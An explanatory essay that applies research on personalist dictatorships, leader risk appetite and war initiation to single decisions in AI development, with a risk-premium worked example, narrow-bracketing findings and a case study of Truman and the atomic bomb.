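# Single decisions in AI development and what research on leaders and war says about them

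## What is known about leaders and war, and why ordinary AI development does not fit it

Political scientists who study leaders and war examine how much leaders, and the institutions around them, affect whether states start military conflicts. For several generations, the field's best-known theories left out individuals and explained war by the size of armies, economic development, the structure of the international system, or whether a country was a democracy or a dictatorship. More recent statistical studies include leaders again and have two main findings. Leaders whom nobody at home can restrain start more conflicts than other leaders do, and some people take office more willing to use force than others, whatever political system they govern.

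Artificial intelligence (AI) may give a small number of people comparable choices. A president might order a crash program to build a very capable system, or order an attack on someone else's. The findings about war may apply directly to a few such cases. But most AI development is nothing like a declaration of war, and how far the findings apply depends on what the researchers counted.

### Four kinds of dictatorship

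Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, distinguishes dictators who answer to somebody from those who answer to no one, and objects that earlier research grouped them together when comparing democracies with all other governments. A party secretary whom colleagues can dismiss has reason to fear losing a war, much as a prime minister has. Political scientists call the people who can dismiss a leader the domestic audience: voters in a democracy, senior party officials or military officers in a dictatorship.

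Dictatorships fall into four types, depending on whether insiders can punish or remove the leader and whether civilians or soldiers hold power. In a *machine*, civilian insiders, usually the upper ranks of a ruling party, can check the leader, as in Communist Hungary. In a *junta*, senior officers rule together and the leader has to consult them, as in Brazil after 1964. A *boss* is a civilian leader whom insiders cannot check, such as Saddam Hussein, and a *strongman* is a military leader in the same position, such as Idi Amin in Uganda or Muammar Gaddafi in Libya. Boss and strongman regimes are both *personalist*, meaning that one leader controls appointments and the security forces, and no group of insiders can reliably punish or remove that leader. Machines and juntas are classed with democracies as *institutionalized* regimes, in which others can punish or remove the leader.

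Weeks expected machines, which are civilian autocracies where other elites can constrain the leader, to be no more warlike than democracies. She expected juntas to be more warlike, because officers learn to see force as a routine option and to distrust diplomacy. She also expected personalist regimes to be more warlike than machines and democracies. She thought it would matter little whether the ruler was a military officer or a civilian, because anyone who manages to gather that much power is likely to be aggressive.

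Weeks classified each country using raw data from Barbara Geddes, a specialist on dictatorships who had compiled yes-or-no answers about how individual regimes worked. Eight of the questions concern how free the leader is from constraints on personal rule, and the share of yes answers gives a personalism score between 0 and 1. In later work Weeks counted a regime as personalist if it scored above 0.5. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but that matters less than it might because most regimes score close to 0 or 1. A more serious problem is that many regimes fit none of the four categories. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, notes that Weeks's scheme leaves about 30 percent of all dictatorship-years in a residual category.

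### What counts as starting a conflict

The outcome in these studies is usually the start of a militarized interstate dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. This category is much broader than war and can include an ultimatum or a border skirmish. The initiator is the state that makes the first military move, but it is not always the state to blame, because a government that expects an attack may move first. Some recorded disputes are minor incidents that no national leader authorized. Kim therefore repeated the analysis with other definitions, such as counting only disputes in which a state used force, or only full international crises.

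Each row of the data is a *directed dyad-year*, meaning one possible initiator, one possible target and one year. Iraq's conduct toward Kuwait in 1990 and Kuwait's conduct toward Iraq that year are separate rows. A row gets a one if the first state started a new dispute with the second that year and a zero otherwise. This lets researchers allow for the facts about a pair of countries that most affect whether they fight, such as distance, alliances, trade and the balance of military power. Kim's version has 849,862 rows for the years 1946 to 2000, and nearly all of them are zeros. So "three times as likely" means three times a very small probability for any one pair in any one year. These small probabilities add up because a ruler has well over a hundred possible targets and may stay in power for decades.

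Weeks found large differences among dictatorships, and that civilian regimes with powerful elite audiences were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Kim's later analysis, which uses the same four types but a newer classification of regimes, shows roughly how large the differences are. The table converts its coefficients into the odds of starting a dispute relative to a democracy, which is set at 1.0. Because disputes are so rare, these relative odds are nearly the same as relative probabilities. "Pair effects" means that the model includes a separate underlying rate of conflict for each pair of countries.

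| Regime | No allowance for rivalry | Territorial rivalries | Territorial rivalries and pair effects | All rivalries and pair effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first column is close to what Weeks expected, except that bosses rank above strongmen. Machines are statistically indistinguishable from democracies, and juntas and strongmen are well above both. But the size of the gap depends on how disputes are counted. When Kim counted them per country and year, without splitting them by target, boss regimes started 1.5 to 1.7 times as many as democracies, depending on the model.

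### How much of this is rivalry over territory

The conditions that bring a military regime to power can also lead to fighting. A state whose neighbor claims part of its land needs a large army, which gains money and political influence and may eventually take over the government. The same neighbor also makes armed disputes more likely. If this is the usual pattern, hostile neighbors produce both the junta and the fighting, and the officers only appear belligerent.

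Kim tested this in three steps. Juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rival, depending on the list of rivalries used, and the other three types of dictatorship did not show this pattern. When Kim added territorial rivalries to the model of disputes, the difference between juntas and machines became statistically insignificant. When Kim split the disputes by subject, military regimes were more aggressive than machines only in disputes over land. This suggests that officers do not simply like using force, since they ought then to use it more in other disputes too.

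The last column of the table probably corrects too much. One of the two lists of rivalries defines a rivalry as a pair of states that have had at least three militarized disputes over the same issues, so the model partly uses disputes to explain disputes. Kim also grants that military rulers may pick rivalries on purpose. But the conclusion about juntas does not depend on the rivalry measures, because pair effects alone bring juntas down to about 1.4, slightly below machines.

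The finding about bosses, or civilian personalist regimes, still holds. They start the most disputes in all of Kim's main models. In the models behind the table, accounting for rivalry widens their lead over juntas and strongmen, but not over machines (civilian regimes that are not personalist). Bosses also stand out specifically in disputes that are not about territory, as most quarrels over AI would be.

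Other findings look less certain. Strongmen are as unrestrained as bosses, but once the model controls for all rivalries and pair effects, the rate at which they start disputes can no longer be distinguished from that of democracies. Machines start significantly more disputes than democracies in most of Kim's models, although Weeks found the two equally peaceful. Monarchies start the fewest disputes of all, even though one would expect a single ruler to get his way there. Kim suggests that royal families and consultative councils may share power more than outsiders assume. That may be true, but it is an explanation after the fact. The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that civilian dictators whom no insiders can restrain start more disputes than other rulers. It is weaker support for the broad claim that unrestrained power makes every ruler more warlike.

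### Three channels

At least three mechanisms could explain why even the narrow claim is true, and they have quite different implications for applying it elsewhere.

One possible explanation for the belligerence of personalist regimes is selection. People who seize a state through a coup, a civil war or a revolution have already risked their lives and won, and they tend to believe that force works. Personalist regimes may have more of these people at the top. If so, the belligerence is a trait of the leader, and it would show from the first day in office and persist, at least as an inclination, under a stronger constitution.

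Leaders are also more belligerent when no one can punish them for failure. A leader who will keep office after a lost war suffers less from defeat, and so will accept worse odds. This belligerence comes from the leader's situation, so the same ruler should grow more careful once insiders gain the power to remove them.

The third concerns information. Subordinates who owe their jobs and perhaps their lives to the leader have little reason to report that the enemy is stronger than the leader believes. *When personalism matters* (2024), an article on nuclear technology and conflict, points to intelligence officials who withhold unwelcome findings for fear of reprisal. Even a cautious leader in this position would start wars based on estimates that nobody dared to correct.

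Research on revolutions comes closest to testing the first channel against the second. Scholars agree that countries which have just had a revolution are unusually likely to get into military conflicts. Existing explanations focused mainly on the international system, though earlier research had also shown that revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power. In *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, Colgan and Weeks (2014) added that revolutions also often end in personalist rule. They found that revolutions that produced personalist dictatorships were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that produced other forms of government. Revolutionaries came to power in both groups, so the kind of person who leads a revolution is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the most ruthless revolutionaries may be the ones who manage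 to get rid of their colleagues, in which case selection could still explain the gap.

The information channel has much less statistical support because the personalism score doesn't separate subordinates' inability to punish a leader from their fear of speaking. A leader who controls appointments and the secret police has subordinates with both problems, so researchers can't tell from counts of disputes which one was responsible. Historians can sometimes separate the two when they have access to what a ruler was told before an invasion.

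Some scholars doubt that limits on a leader's power explain war. As Kim recounts, Lai and Slater argued in 2006 that such limits explain little, and that military regimes fight because they lack a party organization to keep society in order and so need foreign conflict to rally support. Debs and Goemans (2010) looked at what happens to dictators after they lose power. Military rulers and monarchs are more likely than civilian dictators to end up dead or in prison, so they try harder to keep power and find it more difficult to make peaceful concessions. The boss result has held up and monarchies tend to be peaceful, which counts against both theories as general explanations.

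### Regimes and the people who run them

The findings so far, apart from the selection channel, are *regime-level findings*. They link behavior to the institutions around a leader and would apply to whoever held the office. A *leader-level finding* links behavior to the person's own beliefs, experience or temperament, whatever the institutions. A regime-level finding about dictatorships can't be used to distinguish between two American presidents, and it doesn't apply directly to the head of a company. A leader-level finding might be useful in both cases.

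The largest body of leader-level evidence comes from Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015), whose book *Why Leaders Fight* uses a dataset of world leaders from 1875 to 2004. The dataset records more than twenty attributes of each leader, including military service, childhood, marriage and children. *Introducing the LEAD Dataset*, the research note that describes it, specifies that the experiences date from before the leader took power, so a war in office cannot have caused them. The team used these histories to build a risk score, a rough measure of how much danger a leader will accept for a given expected gain. They concluded that leaders' attributes shape military behavior about as much as the international system or domestic institutions do, and at times more.

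*What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) summarizes an analysis of more than 2,500 leaders and highlights two experiences linked to going to war, which are taking part in a rebellion and serving in the military without seeing combat. Most rebellions fail, so joining one is a gamble, and a person who survives it and comes to power has learned that gambles can succeed. Soldiers who never fought know the uses of force but have not faced death in battle. Kaiser Wilhelm II, who led Germany into the First World War, fits the second description. So does Jimmy Carter, a submariner who saw no combat and was not considered an aggressive president. The researchers cite Carter as a reminder that these findings are averages.

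The same summary reports that the two levels interact. A risk-prone leader raises the chance of war far more in an autocracy than in a democracy, because an autocrat faces fewer constraints on acting on that inclination. On this reading, leaders' temperaments vary under every regime, but the regime determines how much that variation affects policy.

Some evidence fits this pattern less well. *Checks and Balances*, a chapter in an online course text, combines Weeks's regime types with a separate estimate of each leader's willingness to use force. It finds that a more willing leader made a new dispute clearly more likely in boss regimes and machines, but made almost no difference in democracies, juntas and strongman regimes. That would divide dictatorships by whether they are civilian or military rather than by whether they are restrained. The analysis deserves little weight alone because it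 includes hardly any of the usual controls, and the chapter warns that the pattern may be a statistical artifact. Still, it agrees with Kim on two points that are hard to explain by restraint alone, that strongmen look mild and that machines do not always restrain their leaders.

Similarity between leaders may also matter. DiLorenzo and Rooney (2025), in *Leader similarity and international conflict*, used the same biographical data to measure how much the leaders of two countries have in common. Pairs with more similar backgrounds had significantly fewer militarized disputes between 1946 and 2004. The paper's explanation is that people with shared experiences trust each other more easily. If this is right, the danger a leader poses may depend partly on who leads the other country.

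### A capability short of a weapon

Of all this research, the work on nuclear latency is closest to the situation with AI, because it concerns a technology that builds up over years before anyone uses it. A state has nuclear latency when it could make nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not done so. Researchers identify latent states by looking for plants, even laboratory-scale ones, that can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel into plutonium. Earlier studies disagreed about whether latent states start more conflicts. *When personalism matters*, published in the March 2026 issue of *Cooperation and Conflict*, argues that they disagreed because they ignored regime type.

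The proposed mechanism is emboldenment. A ruler who thinks that the mere ability to build a bomb, known as latency, will deter retaliation sees the use of force as less risky. In most governments other people can question that belief, but in a personalist regime nobody can. In data from 1945 to 2000, latency raised the yearly probability that a state would start a dispute from about 0.00015 to about 0.00021, or some 40 percent, for an otherwise average pair of countries. The effect grew with the personalism score, but it was statistically distinguishable from zero only above a score of about 0.66, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. Since most regimes score near 0 or near 1, the result is effectively a comparison between two clusters, not evidence of a steady increase across the scale.

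The article also reviews an earlier attempt to find the effect in the leaders themselves, which failed because hawkish leaders of latent states started no more disputes than dovish ones. In this area of research, the regime-level explanation therefore does better than the leader-level one, although personalist rulers tend to be hawks and the two explanations are never entirely separate.

*When personalism matters* also finds that personalist regimes were more likely to pursue latency in the first place. The predicted probability was 9.9 percent under personalist regimes and 5.3 percent under others, and the relationship held when the analysis compared each country only with itself over time. The outcome here is a technical capacity rather than armed conflict.

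### The objection from incremental development

It would be hard to build the same kind of dataset for AI. Each row would need an actor, a year, and a one or a zero for whether an event happened, but ordinary AI development has no obvious event to record. AI capability grows by *incremental development*. An engineer finds a cheaper way to run a training job, a team assembles better data, a purchasing department orders another building full of chips, and investors fund another year of work. Thousands of such choices go into each new model, most of them made inside companies, and none of them settles the outcome. A historian could later identify the date on which machines first managed some task, even though nobody decided on that date that they should.

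The difficulty goes deeper than coding, because each of the three channels requires a person whose approval starts something. A reckless temperament matters when one person determines the result. When thousands of people in several competing firms share the choice, the reckless and the cautious largely cancel out, and competition affects the pace more than character does. Voters or generals can punish a ruler for a lost war because they know who ordered it and how it went, but no one can hold a single engineer, or even a single chief executive, responsible for the general level of AI capability. A company that held back would mostly lose ground to one that did not. Bad news about a small technical step comes back within days, from tests and customers, and the next step can correct the last, whereas an invasion offers no such chance.

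Most of these people also work outside the chain of command that the regime types describe. Knowing whether a politburo can remove a general secretary helps explain how a state is led, but it is little help in working out who approves a training run at a private firm. On this view, the research on war doesn't address AI development, and anyone who quotes it in a discussion of AI is relying on its authority when its evidence doesn't apply.

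This seems right as a description of ordinary AI development. But wars can also develop gradually, and a gradual technology project can still depend on one decision. Rivalries between states build up over decades, and governments often end up at war through a series of mobilizations and ultimatums. Nuclear latency takes thousands of engineers many years to develop, yet regime type still predicts who pursues it, probably because an enrichment plant is normally a state project that somebody near the top had to approve. Whether a process includes a *single decision* therefore matters more than whether it is gradual. A single decision is a choice that is hard to reverse, made at an identifiable moment by a person or small group with the authority to say yes or no.

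At least four decisions in AI development might be comparable to a leader's decision to go to war. A government could launch a megaproject, a very large state-directed program with its own budget, leadership and goal, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. The closest statistical precedent is Way and Weeks's finding that personalist regimes are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A government could also nationalize a private AI developer, either all at once or gradually. A company or a government could release a system that it already knew to be dangerous. Finally, a state could bomb or sabotage a rival's data centers in a preventive attack, one meant to stop the rival from gaining power later when no attack by that rival is imminent. Rachel Whitlark has studied this kind of choice in the case of nuclear programs. Only an armed strike of this kind would appear in the war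 researchers' data, coded as a one for that pair of countries in that year. Applying the research to the other three decisions requires showing that they are similar enough to decisions about war.

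## When a leader's risk appetite can change the outcome

Invading a country and releasing an AI model are very different events, so any comparison has to rest on how people make the choice. A choice resembles the start of a war when it has five properties. Three of them define a single decision: it happens at an identifiable moment, one person or a small group has the authority to make it, and it is hard to reverse. The other two are that the people deciding have a real option to refuse and that they recognize the danger at the time. A choice may have only some of these properties, and each missing one makes a different part of the research on leaders less applicable.

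### Why each property matters

Researchers who study war match each dispute to the leader in office when it began, so they need to know when it began. Nobody can attribute a program that grew under three presidents to one president's temperament.

The findings about presidents and dictators apply most directly to AI decisions where one person's approval is both necessary and sufficient. When several people or companies are involved, the outcome can be more cautious or riskier than most of them would choose. The most cautious member of a committee can block a decision that requires everyone's agreement, whereas if any one of five companies can release a dangerous system by itself, the outcome depends on the boldest company, however careful the other four are. The average risk appetite of the people involved would not predict much in either case.

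The leader must also have a real option to refuse. When an enemy has already invaded, bold and timid leaders alike will usually fight, so we can infer little about them from it. The war findings concern governments that made the first military move, most of which could have held back. An AI decision is comparable only if the leader has the formal power to refuse and could use it without immediately losing office or exposing the country to attack.

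If a choice is easy to undo, bold and cautious leaders may reach the same outcome, because the bold leader tries it, sees it fail and stops. Choices in war are rarely easy to undo. Publishing the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is also hard to undo, since nobody can recall the copies.

Finally, risk appetite can affect a decision only when the leader knows of the danger. A leader who approves a harmful step because they think it is safe is acting out of ignorance rather than boldness. The person with authority must know of the danger, and what they know may be very different from what the engineers know, as it was when the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986. This property matters more for leader-level findings than for regime-level ones, because the information channel operates precisely when the leader does not see the danger.

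### A worked example

Economists usually measure risk appetite as follows. Suppose a person assigns a value v(x) to each outcome x and judges a gamble by the average of those values. If the person dislikes risk, v rises more and more slowly as x increases, so losing 100 hurts more than gaining 100 helps. The person then values the gamble the same as a guaranteed amount below its average outcome. This amount is the *certainty equivalent*, and the difference between it and the average outcome is the *risk premium*. If doing nothing gains nothing, the gamble is worth taking only when its average outcome exceeds the premium.

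The textbook chapter *13.4 Risk Aversion* derives the premium by approximating the same quantity in two ways. Call the average outcome μ, its standard deviation σ and the certainty equivalent CE. A straight line through the average gives the value of the certain amount as roughly v(μ) + v′(μ)(CE − μ). A curve with one more term gives the average value of the gamble as roughly v(μ) + ½v″(μ)σ². The two must be equal, because the person is indifferent between the gamble and the certain amount. Rearranging gives

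μ − CE ≈ ½ × A × σ², where A = −v″(μ) / v′(μ).

A is the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion, and a higher A means a more cautious person. Watt and Gunby (2021) point out in *A new approximation for the risk premium with large risks* that the approximation is valid only for small risks. However, it is exact for risks of any size if A is the same at every level of wealth and the outcomes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The example below assumes both and uses invented numbers. No one has measured A for a real head of government facing such a choice.

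Suppose a gamble has an expected gain of 50 and a standard deviation of 100, in whatever units the leader cares about. A cautious leader with A = 0.02 demands a premium of ½ × 0.02 × 10,000 = 100, which is twice the expected gain, and refuses. A bold leader with A = 0.002 demands only 10 and accepts. Leaders with A above 0.01 would refuse and those below it would accept, so the outcome depends on who holds the office.

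If the gamble is split into 20 steps, each with an expected gain of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 5, and the leaders judge each step alone, the cautious leader's premium per step is ½ × 0.02 × 25 = 0.25 and the bold leader's is 0.025. Both are far below 2.5, so both leaders take all 20 steps. A leader would refuse a step only if their A were above 0.2, ten times the cautious leader's.

Each step has about a 31 percent chance of ending in a loss, the same as the large gamble, but it is much smaller. Cutting a gamble to a twentieth of its size divides the expected gain by 20 but the risk premium by 400, because the premium depends on the square of the standard deviation. Differences in leaders' risk appetite therefore matter much less, relative to the expected gain, in a small step than in the large gamble.

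The three channels from the war research also enter the formula in different places. Temperament is A, freedom from punishment changes what the leader personally stands to lose, and fearful subordinates distort the leader's estimate of σ. But a bell curve describes some AI risks poorly, because a small chance of an enormous disaster can matter far more to a cautious person than the variance suggests.

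### When the steps share a danger

The result for small steps depends on whether the 20 steps are independent. If they are, good and bad results partly offset each other, and the standard deviation of the total is only about 22, so the whole path is much less risky than the single large gamble. If the steps are perfectly correlated, one bad result means 20 bad results, and the standard deviation of the total is 100, the same as for the single gamble.

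| Choice | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Cautious leader's premium | Bold leader's premium | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large gamble | 50 | 100 | 100 | 10 | Bold leader only |
| One of 20 steps, judged alone | 2.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | Both |
| 20 independent steps, judged together | 50 | 22.4 | 5 | 0.5 | Both |
| 20 fully linked steps, judged together | 50 | 100 | 100 | 10 | Bold leader only |

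A cautious leader who considers all 20 linked steps together demands a premium of 100 and refuses at the start. If the same leader considers one step at a time, he or she takes all 20 and ends up with a total risk that he or she would have rejected. The 20 separate premiums add up to only 5. The other 95 comes from the link between the steps, which the leader can't see by looking at any single step.

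Even a partial correlation between steps can push the cautious leader's premium above the expected gain of 50. If every pair of steps has a correlation of ρ, the premium for the whole path is 5 + 95ρ, which exceeds 50 once ρ is above roughly 0.47. Successive AI models could be correlated if, for example, developers checked all of them with a safety test that misses the same dangerous behavior each time.

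Refusing at the start also assumes that the leader cannot learn along the way. If each result arrived immediately, the first of 20 fully linked steps would show how all the others would go, so even a cautious leader should take it and then decide whether to stop. Gradual development therefore amounts to a large gamble only when its steps share a danger that appears late, or when the leader can no longer stop halfway.

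### Do people look at the whole path?

Psychologists and economists call it *narrow bracketing* when people judge each choice separately even though several choices jointly determine the result. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Rabin and Weizsäcker tested how common this is with a pair of decisions adapted from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants chose between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25 percent chance of gaining £10 and, on the same sheet, between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75 percent chance of losing £10.

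Many people take the sure gain and then gamble on the loss. Together these choices give a 25 percent chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75 percent chance of losing £7.60. The opposite pair gives the same chances of gaining £2.50 and losing £7.50, so each outcome is 10 pence better. No sensible preference could favor the first pair, yet 28 percent of participants chose it when playing for real money. When another group saw the four possible combinations already added up, nobody chose it. In a survey of the American public with hypothetical sums in the hundreds of dollars, 66 percent chose the worse pair when the decisions were separate and 6 percent when they were combined.

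Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated from the survey that about 89 percent of people bracket narrowly. That figure rests on the strong assumption that everyone has the same underlying preferences, but more flexible checks also suggested that few people consider their choices together. Neither education nor mathematical skill made a significant difference, which suggests that the problem isn't difficulty with arithmetic.

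The two leaders in the worked example would avoid this trap, because someone whose risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth loses nothing by judging independent gambles separately, as the table's third row shows. They can still go wrong when the steps are linked, because a narrow bracketer ignores any correlation between gambles that belong to different choices.

How far this carries over to heads of government is uncertain. The participants were students and members of the public deciding about money, with no advisers. Rabin and Weizsäcker think narrow bracketing becomes less plausible as the sums grow, though in their laboratory more participants chose the inferior pair when the hypothetical stakes were 100 times larger. They also note that people usually face choices in greater isolation than two questions on one sheet of paper. This seems especially true of a technology program,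 where approvals may come years apart and from different offices.

The more useful result is that people chose very differently when someone else did the adding up, although in one of the survey's other problems 29 percent still chose the inferior pair. Ordinary AI development probably resembles the case in which everybody approves the next step. A leader's caution starts to matter when the leader is asked to approve or reject the entire path, whether by an adviser, in a budget request or under a legal requirement. Whether AI development contains a single decision therefore depends partly on how officials seek approval. They can create one by requesting approval for a whole program, or avoid one by requesting a little money at a time.

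### Momentum and the atomic bomb

A skeptic could accept all of this and still doubt that real leaders face such choices. By the time a question reaches the leader, the skeptic might argue, subordinates have already spent the money, built the equipment and drawn up the plans. The leader just approves what the organization was going to do anyway, and memoirs and textbooks later describe that approval as a decision. If major decisions usually happen this way, the leader's risk appetite explains very little.

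Harry Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb is a hard test because few decisions look more like one person's choice. Truman knew nothing of the Manhattan Project when he became president on April 12, 1945, after Franklin Roosevelt died. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, briefed him fully on April 25. By then, according to a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive (2005), plans for using the bomb were already taking shape, and Groves named Japan as the expected target in his report for the meeting. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9.

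Groves later described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans." He wrote in his memoir, excerpted on the blog Isegoria (2025), that nothing at first committed the United States to using atomic weapons. But the project was extremely costly and took resources from the rest of the war effort, and the commitment to use the bomb grew with the spending. Groves recalled no serious suggestion that the bomb might go unused until after Germany's surrender in May 1945, when a senior War Department official asked whether the plans for Japan should change.

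Several historians broadly agree with him. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, argues that Truman inherited Roosevelt's assumption that the bomb was a legitimate weapon, and that political, psychological and institutional pressures kept him from reexamining it. Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), goes further and denies that Truman took any part in the decision to use the bomb. According to Ross's (2026) review of the book, Wellerstein thinks that Truman's one real intervention before Hiroshima was to support Stimson in removing Kyoto, the former capital, from the target list. Truman apparently believed afterward that the bomb would hit a military base instead of a city, and the second bombing seems to have surprised him.

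Part of this case rests on a lack of evidence. In *Q&A*, an interview by Thomas (2026), Wellerstein reports finding no contemporary evidence that Truman saw the final strike order, which Stimson and General George Marshall approved. Most historians assume someone must have shown it to him. The lack of a document can't settle the question alone, and Wellerstein grants that the record is incomplete and presents his reading as an interpretation.

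Other writers say that Truman did decide. An official U.S. Army history states that there was "never any doubt" of it. According to a summary by the National Security Archive, the historians Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that he made "a real decision" among several forms of diplomacy and warfare. Truman always said he decided, although the National Security Archive (2017) concluded that he claimed more responsibility than the evidence supports. An essay in American Heritage quotes his diary from June 1945, where he called strategy against Japan his "hardest decision to date," but the choice he described was whether to invade or to "bomb and blockade," not whether to use an atomic bomb.

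The historian Peter Kuznick attacks the argument from momentum most directly. He accepts that stopping the project would have taken bold leadership, but denies that this excuses Truman, who had alternatives and knew the danger. Truman could have assured the Japanese that they could keep their emperor, as Stimson urged. He could have let Stalin sign the Allied demand for surrender, which would have signaled that the Soviet Union was about to enter the war. He could also have revealed the bomb before using it. Kuznick admits that nobody can be certain these steps would have worked. He also points out that Stimson had warned Truman that such weapons might destroy civilization, and that in July Truman wrote in his diary of a prophesied "fire destruction."

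Kuznick contrasts Truman with the physicist Arthur Compton. In 1942, when colleagues suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Compton concluded that if the danger was real, nobody must ever build the bomb. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Truman, because Compton faced the question three years earlier, when the project had spent little and had no weapon to give up.

A leader can recognize the large, distant danger of a technology and still not see the immediate one. Kuznick and Wellerstein seem to disagree about whether Truman understood what he was doing, but they are partly discussing different dangers. Truman could have feared what atomic weapons would eventually do to the world while misunderstanding what one was about to do to Hiroshima. His journal from the Potsdam conference that July supports both readings, since it also records his belief that the target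 would be "a purely military one."

The bombing was irreversible, and Truman had the authority to prevent it and a real, though difficult, option to refuse. Of the five properties, the one missing is an identifiable moment of decision, because nobody seems to have asked him for a yes. Groves similarly said, in a remark Kuznick quotes, that Truman "did not so much say 'yes' as not say 'no,'" and that saying no would have taken a lot of nerve.

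That remark points to a difficulty for the worked example, where refusing has no drawbacks or risks. Once a program is well under way, stopping it can be the risky choice. A president who shelved the atomic bomb would have had to answer for every American who died afterward in the war with Japan. A cautious leader in that position may well let the plans proceed, and only an unusually bold one would interfere. Findings that link risk-prone leaders to war therefore carry over in the expected direction only where nothing happens unless the leader acts.

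Truman still had power despite this momentum. Bernstein thinks officials would probably have reconsidered if using the bomb had threatened their postwar aims instead of advancing them. In the same passage as his remark about noninterference, Groves wrote that such decisions must always rest with one man, and he praised Truman's courage in making this one. On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered a halt to further atomic bombing. History News Network finds no record of a final decision by Truman to bomb Hiroshima or Nagasaki, but it cites two archival records of his order to halt.

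Unlike the order to bomb, the order to stop came on a known date from one man, Truman, who now understood what the weapon did to a city and gave the killing of huge numbers of people as his reason. The bombing had been set to continue unless he objected, but from August 10 it would resume only if he ordered it. According to Ross, Wellerstein believes that Truman's insistence on keeping this control and his revulsion at the weapon helped prevent its use in the Korean War.

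## Launching a state megaproject

Harry Truman inherited an atomic bomb program that would have gone ahead without any order from him. But if Franklin Roosevelt had done nothing, the United States would not have had a program on anything like that scale. Launching a megaproject is therefore more like starting a war than Truman's choice was, because a cautious leader can avoid either one by not acting.

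### Five stages of a launch

A launch usually begins with a proposal from scientists, officials or a commission. Someone with authority approves it, a legislature or treasury provides the money, and managers gather people and equipment, often from other work. The last stage is lock-in, when so many jobs, buildings and plans depend on the project that stopping it is harder than continuing.

The ruler matters least at the first stage, when subordinates can sometimes make progress without approval. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, give the example of India's Atomic Energy Commission, which decided in 1969, without Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's permission, to build a small reactor. But they know of no country that has launched a sustained effort to build nuclear weapons without a national leader's backing.

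Approval alone may achieve little, though. Governments announce national missions fairly often, and an announcement commits nobody until money and people follow. The head of government's choice is decisive when the project takes scarce people and equipment from others who want them, since usually nobody else can settle that dispute. In a democracy at peace, the legislature also has to approve the money and can refuse.

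### Roosevelt's approvals

Roosevelt launched the bomb program in several steps. In October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs brought him a letter from Albert Einstein warning that Germany might build a uranium bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which took little boldness, since its first research grant was only $6,000.

On October 9, 1941, Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, told Roosevelt that British scientists thought an atomic bomb was feasible. Roosevelt asked him to speed up the research and find out what a bomb would cost, but to check with him before building anything. In June 1942, with the country at war, Roosevelt approved a plan for the Army to build the plants, which were first estimated to cost about $85 million. On December 2, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, and on December 28 Roosevelt approved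 full-scale production at a cost of several hundred million dollars. The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

The two approvals of 1942 were the decisive ones. Before June, Roosevelt could have let the research continue and never built a plant. After December, the Army was constructing towns and had the highest priority rating for materials, ahead of almost every other wartime program. Only the president could impose that priority on the rest of the war effort. December 28 is probably the best single date for the launch, although the Army had begun buying land months earlier.

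Roosevelt also learned more between steps, so even a cautious president might have agreed to all the early ones. A cautious leader and a bold one would more likely have differed in December 1942, when Roosevelt funded several methods of making bomb material at once, before any had worked at scale. Even then, his temperament may not have mattered much, because he believed Germany might get the bomb first, and most presidents with that belief would probably have made the same decision.

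Congress played hardly any part. The Army hid the spending inside its larger budget, and officials waited until 1944 to tell a few congressional leaders what it was for. An elected president therefore had about as much freedom in running this program as a personalist ruler has in all decisions.

### Who starts nuclear weapons programs

For many years, statistical studies found that a country's political system had little to do with whether it sought nuclear weapons. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argued that those studies, like earlier research on war, had grouped all dictatorships together. When they separated out personalist regimes, they found these much more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons.

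*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), the working paper behind the article, describes the full method. Each row of the data is one country in one year between 1946 and 2009. The outcome is whether the country was pursuing nuclear weapons that year, and a country leaves the data once it has them. Since historians disagree about when secret programs began, Way and Weeks ran each analysis twice, once with each of two independent lists of dates. One list, by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, counts Egypt and Libya as having pursued the bomb. The other, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, leaves both out but includes Sweden and Yugoslavia.

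Way and Weeks also controlled for fewer variables than earlier researchers had. Most studies hold a country's past military disputes constant, because a threatened country has more reason to want the bomb. But personalist rulers start more disputes, so this control removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. It is like estimating how education affects pay while comparing only people in the same occupation. Way and Weeks instead measured danger by the number of neighboring states, which a dictator's personality does not change.

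| Result | Singh and Way dates | Jo and Gartzke dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in pursuit, personalist regimes | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Share of years in pursuit, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of being in pursuit, relative to other regimes | 4.95 | 6.11 |
| Yearly risk of starting, basic model | 2.49 | 2.39 |
| Yearly risk of starting, smallest economies excluded | 3.04 | 3.20 |
| Number of program starts | 17 | 15 |

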